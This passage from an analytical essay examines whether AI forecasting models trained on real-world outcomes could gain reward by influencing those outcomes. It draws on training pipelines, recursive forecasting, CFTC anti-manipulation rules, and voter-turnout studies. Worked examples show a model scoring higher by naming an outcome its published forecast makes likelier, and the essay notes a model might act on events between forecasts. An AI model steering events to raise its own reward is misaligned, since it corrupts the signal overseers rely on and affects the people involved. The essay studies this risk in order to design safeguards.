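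Afifi and colleagues also filter the questions. Each needs at least $5,000 of trading, a forecast date 7 to 90 days before resolution, and a market price between 10% and 90% on that date, so that the crowd hasn't already settled the matter. The price rule also happens to remove some of the questions where a forecaster would gain most from weak influence. If influence is linear with strength *b* = 0.2, a forecaster gains nothing by shading an honest forecast of 50%, but gains about 0.01 by shading one of 10%. Still, 40% of the training questions are about politics and another 34% are about cryptocurrency and finance, all fields where people watch forecasts and can act on them.

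*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption behind these pipelines most plainly. It says that many real-world processes lead to outcomes "that are independent of the model", and gives an election and a court decision as examples. The language model that looks up what happened never sees the forecasts, so it can't adjust the recorded answer to match them. A forecast could also change what happened, but not in these experiments, because the 5,120 events used for training were already over.

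None of the filters these groups describe tests whether a forecast could change the outcome. Their code may contain checks that the papers leave out, and companies that sell forecasts may screen questions privately. But a check for influence would be unusual enough that a paper would probably mention it.

### Why the omission matters more for live training

OpenForesight, the Thinking Machines recipe, and the systems from Turtel and colleagues and from Afifi and colleagues all train on backtests, where the forecast can't influence the outcome, so leaving out a check for such influence does no harm during training.

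*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes training on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions while they were still open. The reward compares the model's forecast with the current market price, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the event. If the developer records the price before the model answers, the forecast can't affect it. If the developer published the forecasts and used a later price as the target, traders could act on the forecasts and move the price, and the reward would depend on the model's influence over traders instead of over the event.

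The omission matters more if developers reuse these filters for live training, and some are moving toward it. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment, but they write that these are "under active exploration." FutureWorld is already live, and the danger would arise if a company ran the same loop and also sold the forecasts.

The choice of reward can make this worse. Chandak and colleagues use a reward for open-ended questions that differs from the usual Brier score. The model names one answer and gives its confidence *q*. A correct answer earns 1 for accuracy plus 1 − (*q* − 1)², and a wrong answer loses *q*². If the named answer has a true chance *p* and the model reports it honestly, the average reward works out as

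*p* + *p*².

The expected open-ended reward always rises with *p*, the probability of the answer the model names, so the model always benefits from making that answer more likely. With a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, a model gains nothing by pushing an event from 20% to 30%, since that makes the event harder to predict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is who will become the next head of some agency. Candidate A has a 25% chance whatever the model says. Candidate B has a 20% chance, but a widely read forecast naming B would raise it to 30%. The average reward is 0.31 for naming A and 0.39 for naming B, so the model does better by naming the candidate it can help than by naming the favorite. A 30% forecast for B would also be accurate, because publishing it raises B's chance to 30%. On a backtest, B's chance would stay at 20% and naming A would be the better choice,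 so the reward does no harm in the setting for which Chandak and colleagues designed it.

### The temperature in Dallas and the words on an earnings call

A screen could start by asking who could change the outcome and whether they would see the forecast. Two examples from Han and colleagues show that the first question is much easier to answer than the second.

One of their training-style questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on 18 April. Nobody who sees the forecast can change the weather overnight. Someone could heat the thermometer, as may have happened in Paris, but a forecast gives them little reason to unless they have also placed a bet. Any sensible screen would pass this question based on its text alone.

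The second comes from the benchmark that Han and colleagues use to compare finished models. They did not train on it, but a developer could easily turn it into yes-or-no training questions. The question is what Google will say during its next earnings call, when executives discuss the company's results with investors. The 22 options include "YouTube", "TikTok", "CAPTCHA", "Anthropic" and "Banana".

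Executives could change the answer through the words they choose, staff through the prepared remarks they help draft, and analysts by asking about a competitor. This is easy to do, since an executive can mention a banana in passing without affecting the business. A forecast has much room to influence only the less likely words, because Google will almost certainly say "YouTube" whatever anybody forecasts.

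Whether the people who could change the outcome would see the forecast depends on the developer. They would not see it in FutureWorld as published, so a question that looks highly influenceable is safe there in practice. If a popular service published the same forecast, the company's investor-relations staff might well notice it, but they would also need a reason to care, such as amusement, a bet or a wish to prove the forecast wrong. If the forecast led an executive to avoid a word, it would be self-defeating, and under the Brier score a model has much less to gain from that than from a self-fulfilling forecast.

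A forecast may also be unable to influence an outcome that one person decides. Chandak and colleagues list a question about the name the new pope would take upon his election on 8 May 2025. He can pick any name, but the cardinals are cut off from the news during the vote, so a forecast issued after the doors close can't reach him. A forecast published a month earlier might reach him, even though the question is worded the same.

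Another benchmark question from Han and colleagues asks for the price of a particular breed of hog in China on a given day. Thousands of farmers and buyers affect that price, none of them by much. If many of them read the same forecast they could move the price together, perhaps by holding back sales in the hope of a better one, although one day gives them little time. A screen that looks only for a single person in control would miss this kind of influence. (How accurately a language model can make such judgments is a separate matter, on which the evidence comes from other kinds of filter.)

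About 2,047 questions pass FutureWorld's existing filters, and the daily batch needs only 500. A fourth filter, screening for outcomes the forecast could influence, could therefore remove up to three-quarters of the questions, including some by mistake, without leaving the batch short. The batch would be less balanced, however, if most of the removals came from a few topics.

### Recursive forecasting: a condition without a test

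In April 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that explicitly includes the missing condition. It begins with a weakness in ordinary training. If developers always reward a model soon after it answers, they can use the true outcome only for events that resolve quickly. For distant events they have to reward answers that look convincing, and the model may learn to produce those.

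Arun's remedy is to replace one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, it works like this:

1. On 7 August, the developers ask the model what it will forecast on 7 September about its own forecast of 7 October.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. They use the answer to reward the August forecast.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use that answer to reward the September forecast.
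4. On 7 November, the result comes in, and they use it to reward the October forecast.

Every reward arrives within about a month. The October forecast is rewarded for matching the actual result, September's for matching October's, and so on back to August. A model that can foresee a mistake in its later forecasts should also expect to avoid that mistake when it makes them, so its best strategy is to forecast the actual result from the start.

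Arun lists the circumstances in which the method helps, and one is that the forecast doesn't substantially affect the resolution. The election may fail this condition, since a well-known forecast could change how people vote. *Future-as-Label* uses elections as an example of independence, but the two don't really conflict, because its elections are over and this one is still to come.

In a second example of a self-fulfilling forecast, several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules for releasing new models. The system forecasts that most of them will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it can't risk being the only slow one, and speeds up. The forecast proves accurate mainly because the companies believed it.

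Arun rightly presents this as a risk for any forecasting scheme, but the recursive version seems more exposed than FutureWorld because it is meant to forecast events months away, which gives people months to react. The chain also adds a new kind of question that a forecast can influence. "What will you forecast in September?" is about the model's own behavior, and if the September model can read the August answer, that answer may affect its forecast, even when the underlying event is one that forecasts can't influence, such as rain. The final step limits the damage, because the real result scores the last forecast, and repeating an old mistake there would not improve the score.

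Arun mentions two ideas from earlier work for handling questions that fail the condition. The developer could ask for a forecast of a world in which nobody consults the forecasting system, or build a model that ignores the direct effect of its forecasts on other people and systems. Arun says that both have problems and would need changes to fit this method. The model may also do other work between forecasts, which could let it act on the events directly. Restricting it to forecasting would prevent this but make it much less useful.

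Arun gives no filter, checklist, threshold or other procedure for deciding which questions meet the condition. The word "substantially" suggests that a little influence is acceptable, which fits the theory, since the gain from weak influence is so small. But a developer following the advice would still have to estimate how strongly a forecast could influence each event and decide how much influence to allow.

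## Prediction-market rules against outcomes that one person can control

Arun leaves developers to decide which events a forecast would substantially affect. US exchanges that offer bets on future events must make a similar decision, because the law requires them to exclude contracts that somebody could easily rig. Their rules are probably the closest practical precedent for an influence screen, although they guard against deliberate manipulation rather than the effects of a forecast.

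### Who decides whether a contract is easy to manipulate

An *event contract* typically pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An exchange that offers event contracts to the American public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures trading, and follow a set of core principles. Core Principle 3 allows the exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Others require it to enforce its contract terms and monitor trading for manipulation.

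The exchange applies the standard itself. It *self-certifies* a contract by telling the CFTC in writing that the contract complies with the law, and it can open trading the next business day. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule the CFTC published in June, says the agency has limited power to stop a contract after that. If its staff think a contract is easy to manipulate, the CFTC can suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement case.

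Self-certification was a light burden when exchanges listed few event contracts. They listed about five a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a March notice that asked for public comment before the agency drafted a rule. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that older exchanges have complained that prediction markets use self-certification to open new contracts without explicit approval.

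A developer who screens training questions has a similar problem on a larger scale. Turtel and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for one training set, about 60 times the number of contracts that exchanges certified in 2025. However, one certification can cover a whole series, as Kalshi's filing on rain in New York appears to do. A developer who generates questions from templates could likewise review each template once.

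The CFTC's guidance on Core Principle 3, known as Appendix C, focuses on the data used to settle a contract. An exchange should consider whether the settlement figure is reliable, public and timely, and whether a trader could distort it for profit. A figure that comes from very few transactions or participants is a warning sign. The CFTC wrote this mainly for contracts that settle on a price, and the equivalent of that price in a bet on rain is the climate report.

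The law also contains a phrase that resembles an influence screen but applies only to a contract's buyer and seller. One category of commodity in the statute covers occurrences "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". The phrase doesn't apply to someone who acts on the market's odds without trading, such as a depositor who sees an alarming forecast and empties an account.

### Injuries, fights and referees

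On 12 March 2026 the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight sent exchanges an advisory on event contracts. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026) reprints the announcement, in which the division reminds exchanges of their duties under Core Principle 3 and Appendix C. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) quotes the most specific passage. Staff encouraged exchanges to consider whether some sports contracts are easier to manipulate than others, such as those that settle on:

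- an injury to an individual player
- unsportsmanlike conduct
- a physical altercation between players
- the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decisions

Someone can bring about any of these deliberately, often without changing who wins. A player can fake an injury alone. The final score is harder to rig because everyone on the field affects it, and the other players may offset what a bribed player does. For the same reason, other aggregate results are preferable to individual ones, such as a national inflation figure rather than the price in a single shop.

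The advisory doesn't ban any of these contracts, but Bloomberg Government reports that CFTC staff asked exchanges to talk to them before opening markets that might be vulnerable. After listing a contract, exchanges must monitor trading in real time, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*.

Read literally, the warning about one person or a small group would cover much more than sport. The National Law Review, a legal news site, observes that it describes many political and geopolitical markets. The question of how often Trump would say "Ukraine" fits it exactly. A committee with twelve votes sets US interest rates, and it isn't obvious whether twelve is a small group. An influence screen based on control by one person or a small group would need a cutoff for group size, and the CFTC staff's examples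 don't give one.

### The separate public-interest test

The CFTC can also prohibit an event contract as contrary to the public interest. This power is easy to confuse with the manipulation standard, partly because the agency considers manipulation under both.

| | Manipulation standard | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All | Those involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming |
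| Who applies it | The exchange, before listing | The CFTC, after the exchange has certified the contract |
| What it asks | Could somebody easily rig this? | Do the likely harms outweigh the contract's usefulness? |
| If the contract fails | The exchange may not list it | The CFTC may prohibit it |

Congress can't have meant the five activities as a list of things that are easy to rig, since a football championship is gaming and is quite hard to fix. (The CFTC may also add similar activities to the list by rule.) In the June proposal, the CFTC set out the factors it would weigh for contracts within the five. In a contract's favor, it would count:

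- its use to businesses that want to hedge a risk
- the information in its price
- support for responsible innovation
- the chance that a ban would push trading to less regulated foreign markets

It would count four factors against the contract: a particular risk of manipulation, weaknesses in how the contract settles, leaks of inside information, and strain on the exchange's ability to police trading. No single factor is decisive, so a contract with some risk of manipulation could still pass.

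Another factor against a contract is that only insiders can form an informed view of the outcome. The CFTC's examples are bets on where a military attack will occur and on the calls a referee will make in a specific game. Soldiers and referees are usually barred from trading on what they know, and everyone else is guessing, so the price conveys little information.

Two of these considerations are unsuitable for an influence screen. The first is the CFTC's objection to contracts on purely random outcomes. It considers a contract on a roulette wheel likely to be contrary to the public interest because its price can't inform anybody. A fair roulette wheel is ideal for an influence screen, since no forecast can affect it, although a developer would still leave it out because a model has nothing to learn beyond the odds. The second is whether people act on the price, which the CFTC counts in a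 contract's favor. It suggests that hotels could adjust their rates, and restaurants their staffing, in response to the odds on a local team. The agency also quotes a 1976 committee that praised futures prices for guiding production, storage and consumption. If a high forecast for the price of corn leads farmers to plant more of it, the forecast helps to lower the price. The CFTC treats that effect as a benefit, but in training it would let a model's forecast affect its own reward.

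The CFTC also lists subjects that fall outside the public-interest test, including inflation, interest rates, elections, legislative votes, appointments and awards. The manipulation standard still applies to them. A developer who used the five activities as a list of topics to exclude would therefore remove questions about football and keep questions about elections, which is roughly the reverse of what an influence screen should do.

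The CFTC has used this power twice, in 2012 and 2023, both times against contracts on political outcomes. It now says it was wrong to treat elections as gaming. Its latest proposal appeared on 12 June 2026. Jarvis (2026), in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*, reported on 23 November that the agency had sent a final rule to the White House. The final factors may differ from those proposed in June.

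Shaw (2026) criticizes the proposal in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, arguing that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the law and creating red tape for themselves.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

The suspected tampering with the Paris airport sensor is the best-documented case here of a weak resolution source, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. On 15 April 2026 the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C. The Straits Times reported that humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. No neighboring station recorded anything similar on either day of the suspected tampering, according to *Polymarket* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. A heater beside the sensor would explain all of this, whereas a warm air mass would probably have shown up at other stations too.

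Two meteorologists told the French broadcaster BFMTV that natural conditions could hardly account for the readings. Allyn (2026) reported in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* that police were investigating, but the April reports don't establish who was responsible.

If this was tampering, it took very little money. Ta Nea reports that Bubblemaps, a firm that analyzes blockchain records, found a trader who bought "No" shares shortly before the second jump and made 180 times the stake. The Straits Times describes a trader who made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. If this was the same person, the stake was about $120. At that return, a share that pays out a dollar costs about half a cent, so the market price implied a probability of more than 99% that 18°C would be the day's high.

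Published forecasts play a small part in this, because a confident forecast that moves the odds makes the opposite bet cheaper and the reward for tampering larger. If the market had been only 95% sure, the share would have cost five cents and returned 20 times its price. A forecast can defeat itself this way only if someone is willing to risk up to seven years in prison, the maximum penalty for the offense according to Ta Nea.

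The damage to training labels is easier to estimate. Suppose a model correctly gives a 90% chance that the true high will fall in a certain range, and somebody heats the sensor on two days out of 30. If the false reading always lands outside the range, the recorded high falls inside it only 84% of the time. The Brier score then rewards the model for lowering its forecast to 84%, which matches the recorded highs but understates the chance that the true high is in the range.

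Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to Le Bourget airport but didn't reverse the payouts. Critics quoted by Ta Nea said the change meant nothing because the contracts still depended on a single data provider. The contracts appear to have traded on Polymarket's international site, outside the CFTC's rules, so the episode isn't direct evidence that the American standard fails.

A registered exchange can have the same weakness, though. The backup for Kalshi's rain report comes from the same station, so someone who poured water into the gauge could distort both, and a correction might come too late to count. A better backup would come from a different instrument.

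In August 2026 Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel app, to verify some of its weather markets. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, describes these as markets on something people have very little control over. However, people can affect a thermometer's reading more easily than the weather itself, so the new source would help most if it combined readings from many instruments. The Weather Company will also show Kalshi's odds in its app and on its website, so the company that helps settle the bets will also publish forecasts to a wide audience. This would be a poor arrangement for a question whose outcome readers could influence, though it is harmless for rain.

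People can influence the outcomes of some questions about the physical world, even when the measuring instruments work. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' warnings that such bets could lead to disaster. One person can start a fire, which makes the outcome manipulable in the exchange's sense. A forecast could also affect the outcome without any bet. If a power company reads that a fire is likely and switches off its lines, the fire becomes less likely. A screen that passed every question about nature would miss these influences.

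### Words on an earnings call and a reporter's story

Near the end of a quarterly earnings call on 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he had been following a prediction market on which words the company would say. He then read out several of them: Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3.

In this case, one person had complete control over the outcome. It is also closer than the Paris case to a forecast changing its own outcome, because that person had seen the market and publicly reacted to it. The joke was reason enough for him to act, even without a bet. A rule aimed at traders who profit from their own actions would miss anyone who does this for fun.

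The executive on the Coinbase call seems to have reacted to the list of words, whatever their odds. In the straight-line model of influence, that raises *a*, the chance of the event when the forecast is 0, and leaves *b* near zero. A model then gains nothing by publishing 60% for "Web3" instead of 30%, because the executive would say the word either way. If he had wanted to surprise the market, he would have chosen the words with the lowest odds, and the forecasts would have been self-defeating. The call shows that people who control an outcome do sometimes look at these markets, but it isn't enough to estimate *b*. The earnings-call question that Han and colleagues use has the same structure, so it deserves a flag if the forecasts are public.

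A news report can also be a weak resolution source. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. If a contract depends on what the press reported, changing the story may affect the resolution as much as changing the event would. This matters for training because many pipelines settle questions from articles, and Chandak and colleagues take each answer from a single article. Requiring two independent reports would make resolution harder to corrupt, but it would exclude events that only one outlet covered.

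Inside knowledge of an outcome is a separate problem from control over it. Kennedy and colleagues mention a trader who made nearly a million dollars over two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military actions against Iran, which led to suspicions of insider trading. Someone who knows about a strike in advance may have no power over it. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* (2026) discusses an advisory that the CFTC's enforcement staff issued in February 2026 after two cases at Kalshi. Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it doesn't change the outcome, so an influence screen need not flag a question just because somebody already knows the answer.

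An exchange's rules can make a settlement unclear even when the event itself is clear. Kalshi had a market, with $54 million in trading, on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave power. The National Law Review reports that when he was killed, Kalshi paid only partial refunds, citing federal laws against contracts that let traders profit from assassination. A developer who copied the settlement into a training set could end up without a clear yes or no for an event that plainly happened. This is a public-interest problem that a check for manipulation wouldn't catch.

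### What carries over to training questions

Exchanges worry about traders who bet on an outcome and then try to bring it about. These traders have a financial motive and need some way to affect the outcome or the instrument that records it. A forecasting model places no bet, but it can influence outcomes through readers who act for their own reasons. For example, depositors who withdraw their savings after reading a forecast about their bank aren't trying to manipulate anything.

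The difference is greatest for outcomes that depend on many people. Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors. A saboteur who controls one account can't start a run, so the outcome looks safe by the exchange's reasoning. But a forecast that reaches half the depositors and persuades one in ten of them to withdraw affects 500 accounts. Relying on such outcomes protects an exchange because the other people act independently of the saboteur. If many of them read the same forecast, their actions are no longer independent.

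Some of the earlier examples therefore get different answers from the two tests:

| Question | Could one person rig it? | Could readers of a forecast change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will a referee send off a player tonight? | Yes | Only if the referee reads forecasts and cares |
| Will an executive say "Web3" on the call? | Yes | Yes, if the executive is watching |
| Will the airport record a high of 18°C? | Yes, at the sensor | Hardly |
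| Will depositors start a run on this bank? | Usually not | Yes |
| Who will win tonight's football match? | Rarely | Hardly |

One person's control over an outcome is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether a forecast could influence the outcome. A rubric would need a separate entry for outcomes that many readers could change together.

Exchanges can also correct their mistakes in ways that developers can't, because they can see who traded, when and how much. An unusual bet placed minutes before an unusual reading can suggest tampering. In Paris, total betting on each of the two suspicious days was more than double the usual amount for April, according to The Straits Times. A forecast leaves no comparable record of who read it and what they did next. But a developer loses only one training example by dropping a doubtful question, whereas an exchange that drops a popular contract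 loses the revenue from it.

The concern about resolution sources carries over almost unchanged, and it also applies to questions that no forecast could affect. A backtest is safe from influence, but it still contains the false temperature if it includes 15 April. Developers can look for such errors by comparing the record with a second source, such as a neighboring weather station.

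## Experiments and field studies on whether forecasts change events

Screening questions for forecast influence requires evidence of how people respond when they read a forecast, whereas exchanges ask who could rig an outcome. Researchers have measured this response best for voters. Recent experiments have also studied people who believed an AI had predicted their own choices. In several real cases, a forecast seems to have changed events, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

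### Two boxes and an AI that has already predicted the choice

Newcomb's paradox is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick analyzed in 1969. You can take both Box A and Box B, or Box B alone. Box A contains a small sum. A predictor put a larger sum in Box B if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change the contents.

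If the predictor is usually right, people who take only Box B usually end up with more money. You could still argue for taking both boxes, because the contents of Box B are already fixed and Box A is extra.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran this puzzle as an online game with real money, with $1 in Box A and either $3 or nothing in Box B. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and others that a random device had set what was in Box B. They didn't say how accurate the AI was, and no AI actually made any predictions. In a third study, with no money at stake, they asked people what they would do in everyday versions of the puzzle.

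| Setting | Participants | Took only Box B, with an AI predictor | Took only Box B, without a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money game, random wheel for comparison | 200 | 41% | 26% |
| Money game, random generator for comparison | 601 | 45%, or 42% after a chat with the AI | 15.3% |
| Imagined situations | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% |

Across the two money games, prediction by an AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). In one of the imagined situations, you choose whether to go to another job interview after a company has decided whether to offer you a job by predicting that choice. When a human expert made the predictions in these situations, 36.6% of people made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

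Nobody in these three studies saw the prediction before choosing. The studies show that people behave differently when they think somebody has predicted their choice, but not that a forecast of 80% changes their behavior more than a forecast of 30%. In the straight-line model of influence, the effect could be a change in *a* with *b* at zero.

A fourth study, with 201 people, comes closer to measuring *b*. Participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For 101 of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. In this group, the share taking only Box B fell over the rounds to 30.6%, so the predictions became more accurate. For the other 100, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and both their choices and its accuracy stayed about level. Across the two groups, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% even though the predictions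 never changed.

Those figures imply that about 49% of the second group still took only Box B in the last round. So the gap between the groups is about 18 percentage points, which would make *b* roughly 0.18.

However, money could explain much of this gap. When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so people could learn to take the sure dollar without trusting the AI. Naito and Shirado didn't include a random device in this study, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Money doesn't explain everything, though. In the second group, Box B was always full and taking both paid $4 instead of $3, yet people didn't drift toward taking both.

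Some participants did the opposite of what they thought the AI had predicted. After chatting with the AI, one guessed that it had classed them as cautious and took the riskier option. An average effect in one direction can therefore hide people who try to prove a forecast wrong.

### Win probabilities and turnout

An election forecast can give a candidate's expected vote share or probability of winning. Forecasting models usually give probabilities of winning, which seem to affect voters more.

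Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether projected vote shares and win probabilities affect voting, using a game with 1,171 people. Each player joined a team, started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote for the team. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before voting in each of five rounds, they saw a randomly assigned vote share and probability of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

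A survey of 4,151 people suggests why. The researchers described the same imaginary lead either as 55% of the vote or as an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the probability expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

A change in French law provides evidence from real elections. Until 2005, people in the French territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, could still vote after television announced the mainland's exit polls. The reform moved their vote to Saturday, the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with those to the east, which had always voted early. Between the 2002 and 2007 presidential elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from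 55% to 64% in the east. The paper estimates that knowing the exit polls had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and other versions of the calculation give roughly 6 to 14. Exit polls also produced *bandwagon voting*, in which people who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

Parliamentary elections provide a good check on this result. The mainland's results did not settle the western territories' contests for local representatives, so the exit polls should have mattered less. Morton and colleagues found no significant effect on turnout in these elections.

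The western territories have only about 1.5% of the French electorate, and the mainland had already decided nearly every presidential contest. So the exit polls kept people at home without changing who won. A forecast can therefore influence the answer to "What will turnout in Martinique be?" and have no effect on "Who will be president?" (The turnout question also shows that a forecast can influence the outcome of a different question. A screen that examines one question at a time would miss this, although a reward for forecasting the winner wouldn't encourage a model to reduce turnout.)

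*Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout dropped by 3 to 4 points after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before French polling stations closed. In American field experiments reported in *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave people polls that showed either a close race or a lopsided one. The polls changed people's beliefs but not their turnout, and a much larger trial in 2014 also found little relationship between the two. They caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls moved beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*.

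The studies may disagree partly because they delivered their messages differently. According to Westwood and colleagues, earlier messages about close races raised turnout when people heard them by telephone, but not when they came on postcards, which people may never have read.

People probably vote less when the result looks settled. It is much less clear whether an ordinary change in a forecast, say from 55% to 65%, has the same effect.

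### From lower turnout to a different winner

Lower turnout changes the winner only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose 52% of the electorate supports one candidate and 48% the other, and 60% of each group would normally vote. A forecast then gives the leader a 90% chance of winning, and turnout falls by 6.9 points, as in the voting game.

| Who stays home | Leader's share of the vote |
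|---|---|
| Supporters of both candidates equally | 52% |
| Only the leader's supporters | 48.9% |
| Only the leader's supporters, and only the fifth of them who see the forecast | 51.4% |

A forecast hurts the leader only if it discourages the leader's supporters more than the opponent's. In their game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed by direction, but they argue that real audiences are uneven. In 2016 the websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, and Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2%. Confident forecasts plausibly lost her some states, but the experiments can't establish that they did.

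If the effect is uneven, an election forecast is self-defeating, because confidence that the leader will win helps the opponent. Bandwagon voting instead makes the forecast self-fulfilling. The two effects could partly cancel, so even the sign of *b* for an election is uncertain.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, a projection published that summer put possible cases at 1.4 million by early 2015, but the actual number was far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, an online collection of examples, cites the projection as a possible self-defeating forecast. It quotes a later account in which the projection was a "call to arms" that set off the international response, which helped avoid the worst case.

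This projection is probably the best-known example of its kind, but it's weak evidence that the forecast caused the response. Governments also had reports of rising deaths and might have sent help without the projection. It also assumed no further intervention, a condition that didn't hold, so it might have been quite accurate about a world without the response. If a training set dropped that condition, the projection would look like a bad mistake. A model that gave a 90% chance of more than a million cases would get a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible, even though the warning may have saved many lives.

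An exit poll may have changed the result of Denmark's 2009 referendum on the law of succession to the throne. The poll suggested that the proposal might fail, turnout rose in the final hours, and the proposal passed. Some observers concluded that the poll had brought out the proposal's supporters. This conclusion may be premature, according to *Exit polls and voter turnout*. In the paper's formal model, an exit poll can raise or lower turnout, and it also affects people who vote before it is published. For example, some voters might wait for the poll to see whether their vote will matter, so part of a late surge would consist of people who were going to vote anyway.

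A forecast can also affect an event by influencing a single reader. Shortly before the 2016 American election, FBI director James Comey told Congress in a letter that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win was a factor in his decision to send it. If published forecasts contributed to that assumption, they may have contributed to her loss, and an experiment on ordinary voters would not have detected this effect.

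Another case in the collection went in the opposite direction. In July 2017 an untraceable pollster published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a sitting senator from Michigan, by 30% to 26%. He shared the result and soon afterwards said he would take a "hard look" at running. The poll was apparently a hoax, perhaps motivated by a bet, but a sincere forecast could encourage a candidate in the same way.

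Medical risk scores are supposed to change outcomes. Suppose a score gives a patient a 30% chance of a dangerous infection, and the doctor prescribes an antibiotic that lowers the chance to 10%. The score was accurate for the patient without treatment but is too high once the patient is treated. A score can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold intensive care from patients with low predicted survival, more of those patients will die, and the score will look accurate. How much a score changes outcomes depends on the treatment and on how closely doctors follow the score, so a screen can't use one estimate for all medical questions.

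### Prices and shared targets

At about 8:15 PM on the night of the 2018 congressional elections, partial vote counts caused the website FiveThirtyEight's live forecast to mistakenly put the chance of a Republican victory in the House of Representatives at 60%. Westwood and colleagues describe how, before the site soon corrected its method, the odds of a Republican victory on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% and yields on American government bonds rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Financial experts thought that traders expected more inflation under a Republican House.

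An error is useful for measuring influence because it adds no real information about the event. The experts doubted that the jump was noise, since little else was happening in the United States and the only market then trading these bonds was London, where it was 1:00 AM. The design is good but not conclusive, because the partial counts that led to the error were public and some traders may have misread them independently.

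The mistake can hardly have changed who won the House, because most people had already voted. It could have changed the answer to a question about the bond yield at 8:30 that evening, but probably not to one about the yield a week later, because the spike was brief. Whether a forecast could influence the answer to a question can therefore depend as much on when the question resolves as on its subject.

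Credit forecasts can have a more lasting effect. A lender who expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. This can happen even if only the lender sees the forecast, because the lender sets the terms.

Stories about markets are often less reliable than they sound. Readers of the online collection give conflicting accounts of the Black-Scholes model, a formula for pricing options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price). One says option prices were almost random before economists published the formula and converged on it afterwards. Another quotes a "possibly apocryphal" anecdote in which prices had roughly matched the theory all along.

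Over longer periods, a forecast can become a target. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that this applies to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, which may speed up development. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent.

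They compare this with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep that pace.

The comparison is persuasive about the mechanism, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Chips might have improved at nearly the same rate without a shared target. For AGI the direction is unclear too, since a forecast of early arrival could attract investors and also provoke regulators into slowing development, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. (Language models drafted most of their report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

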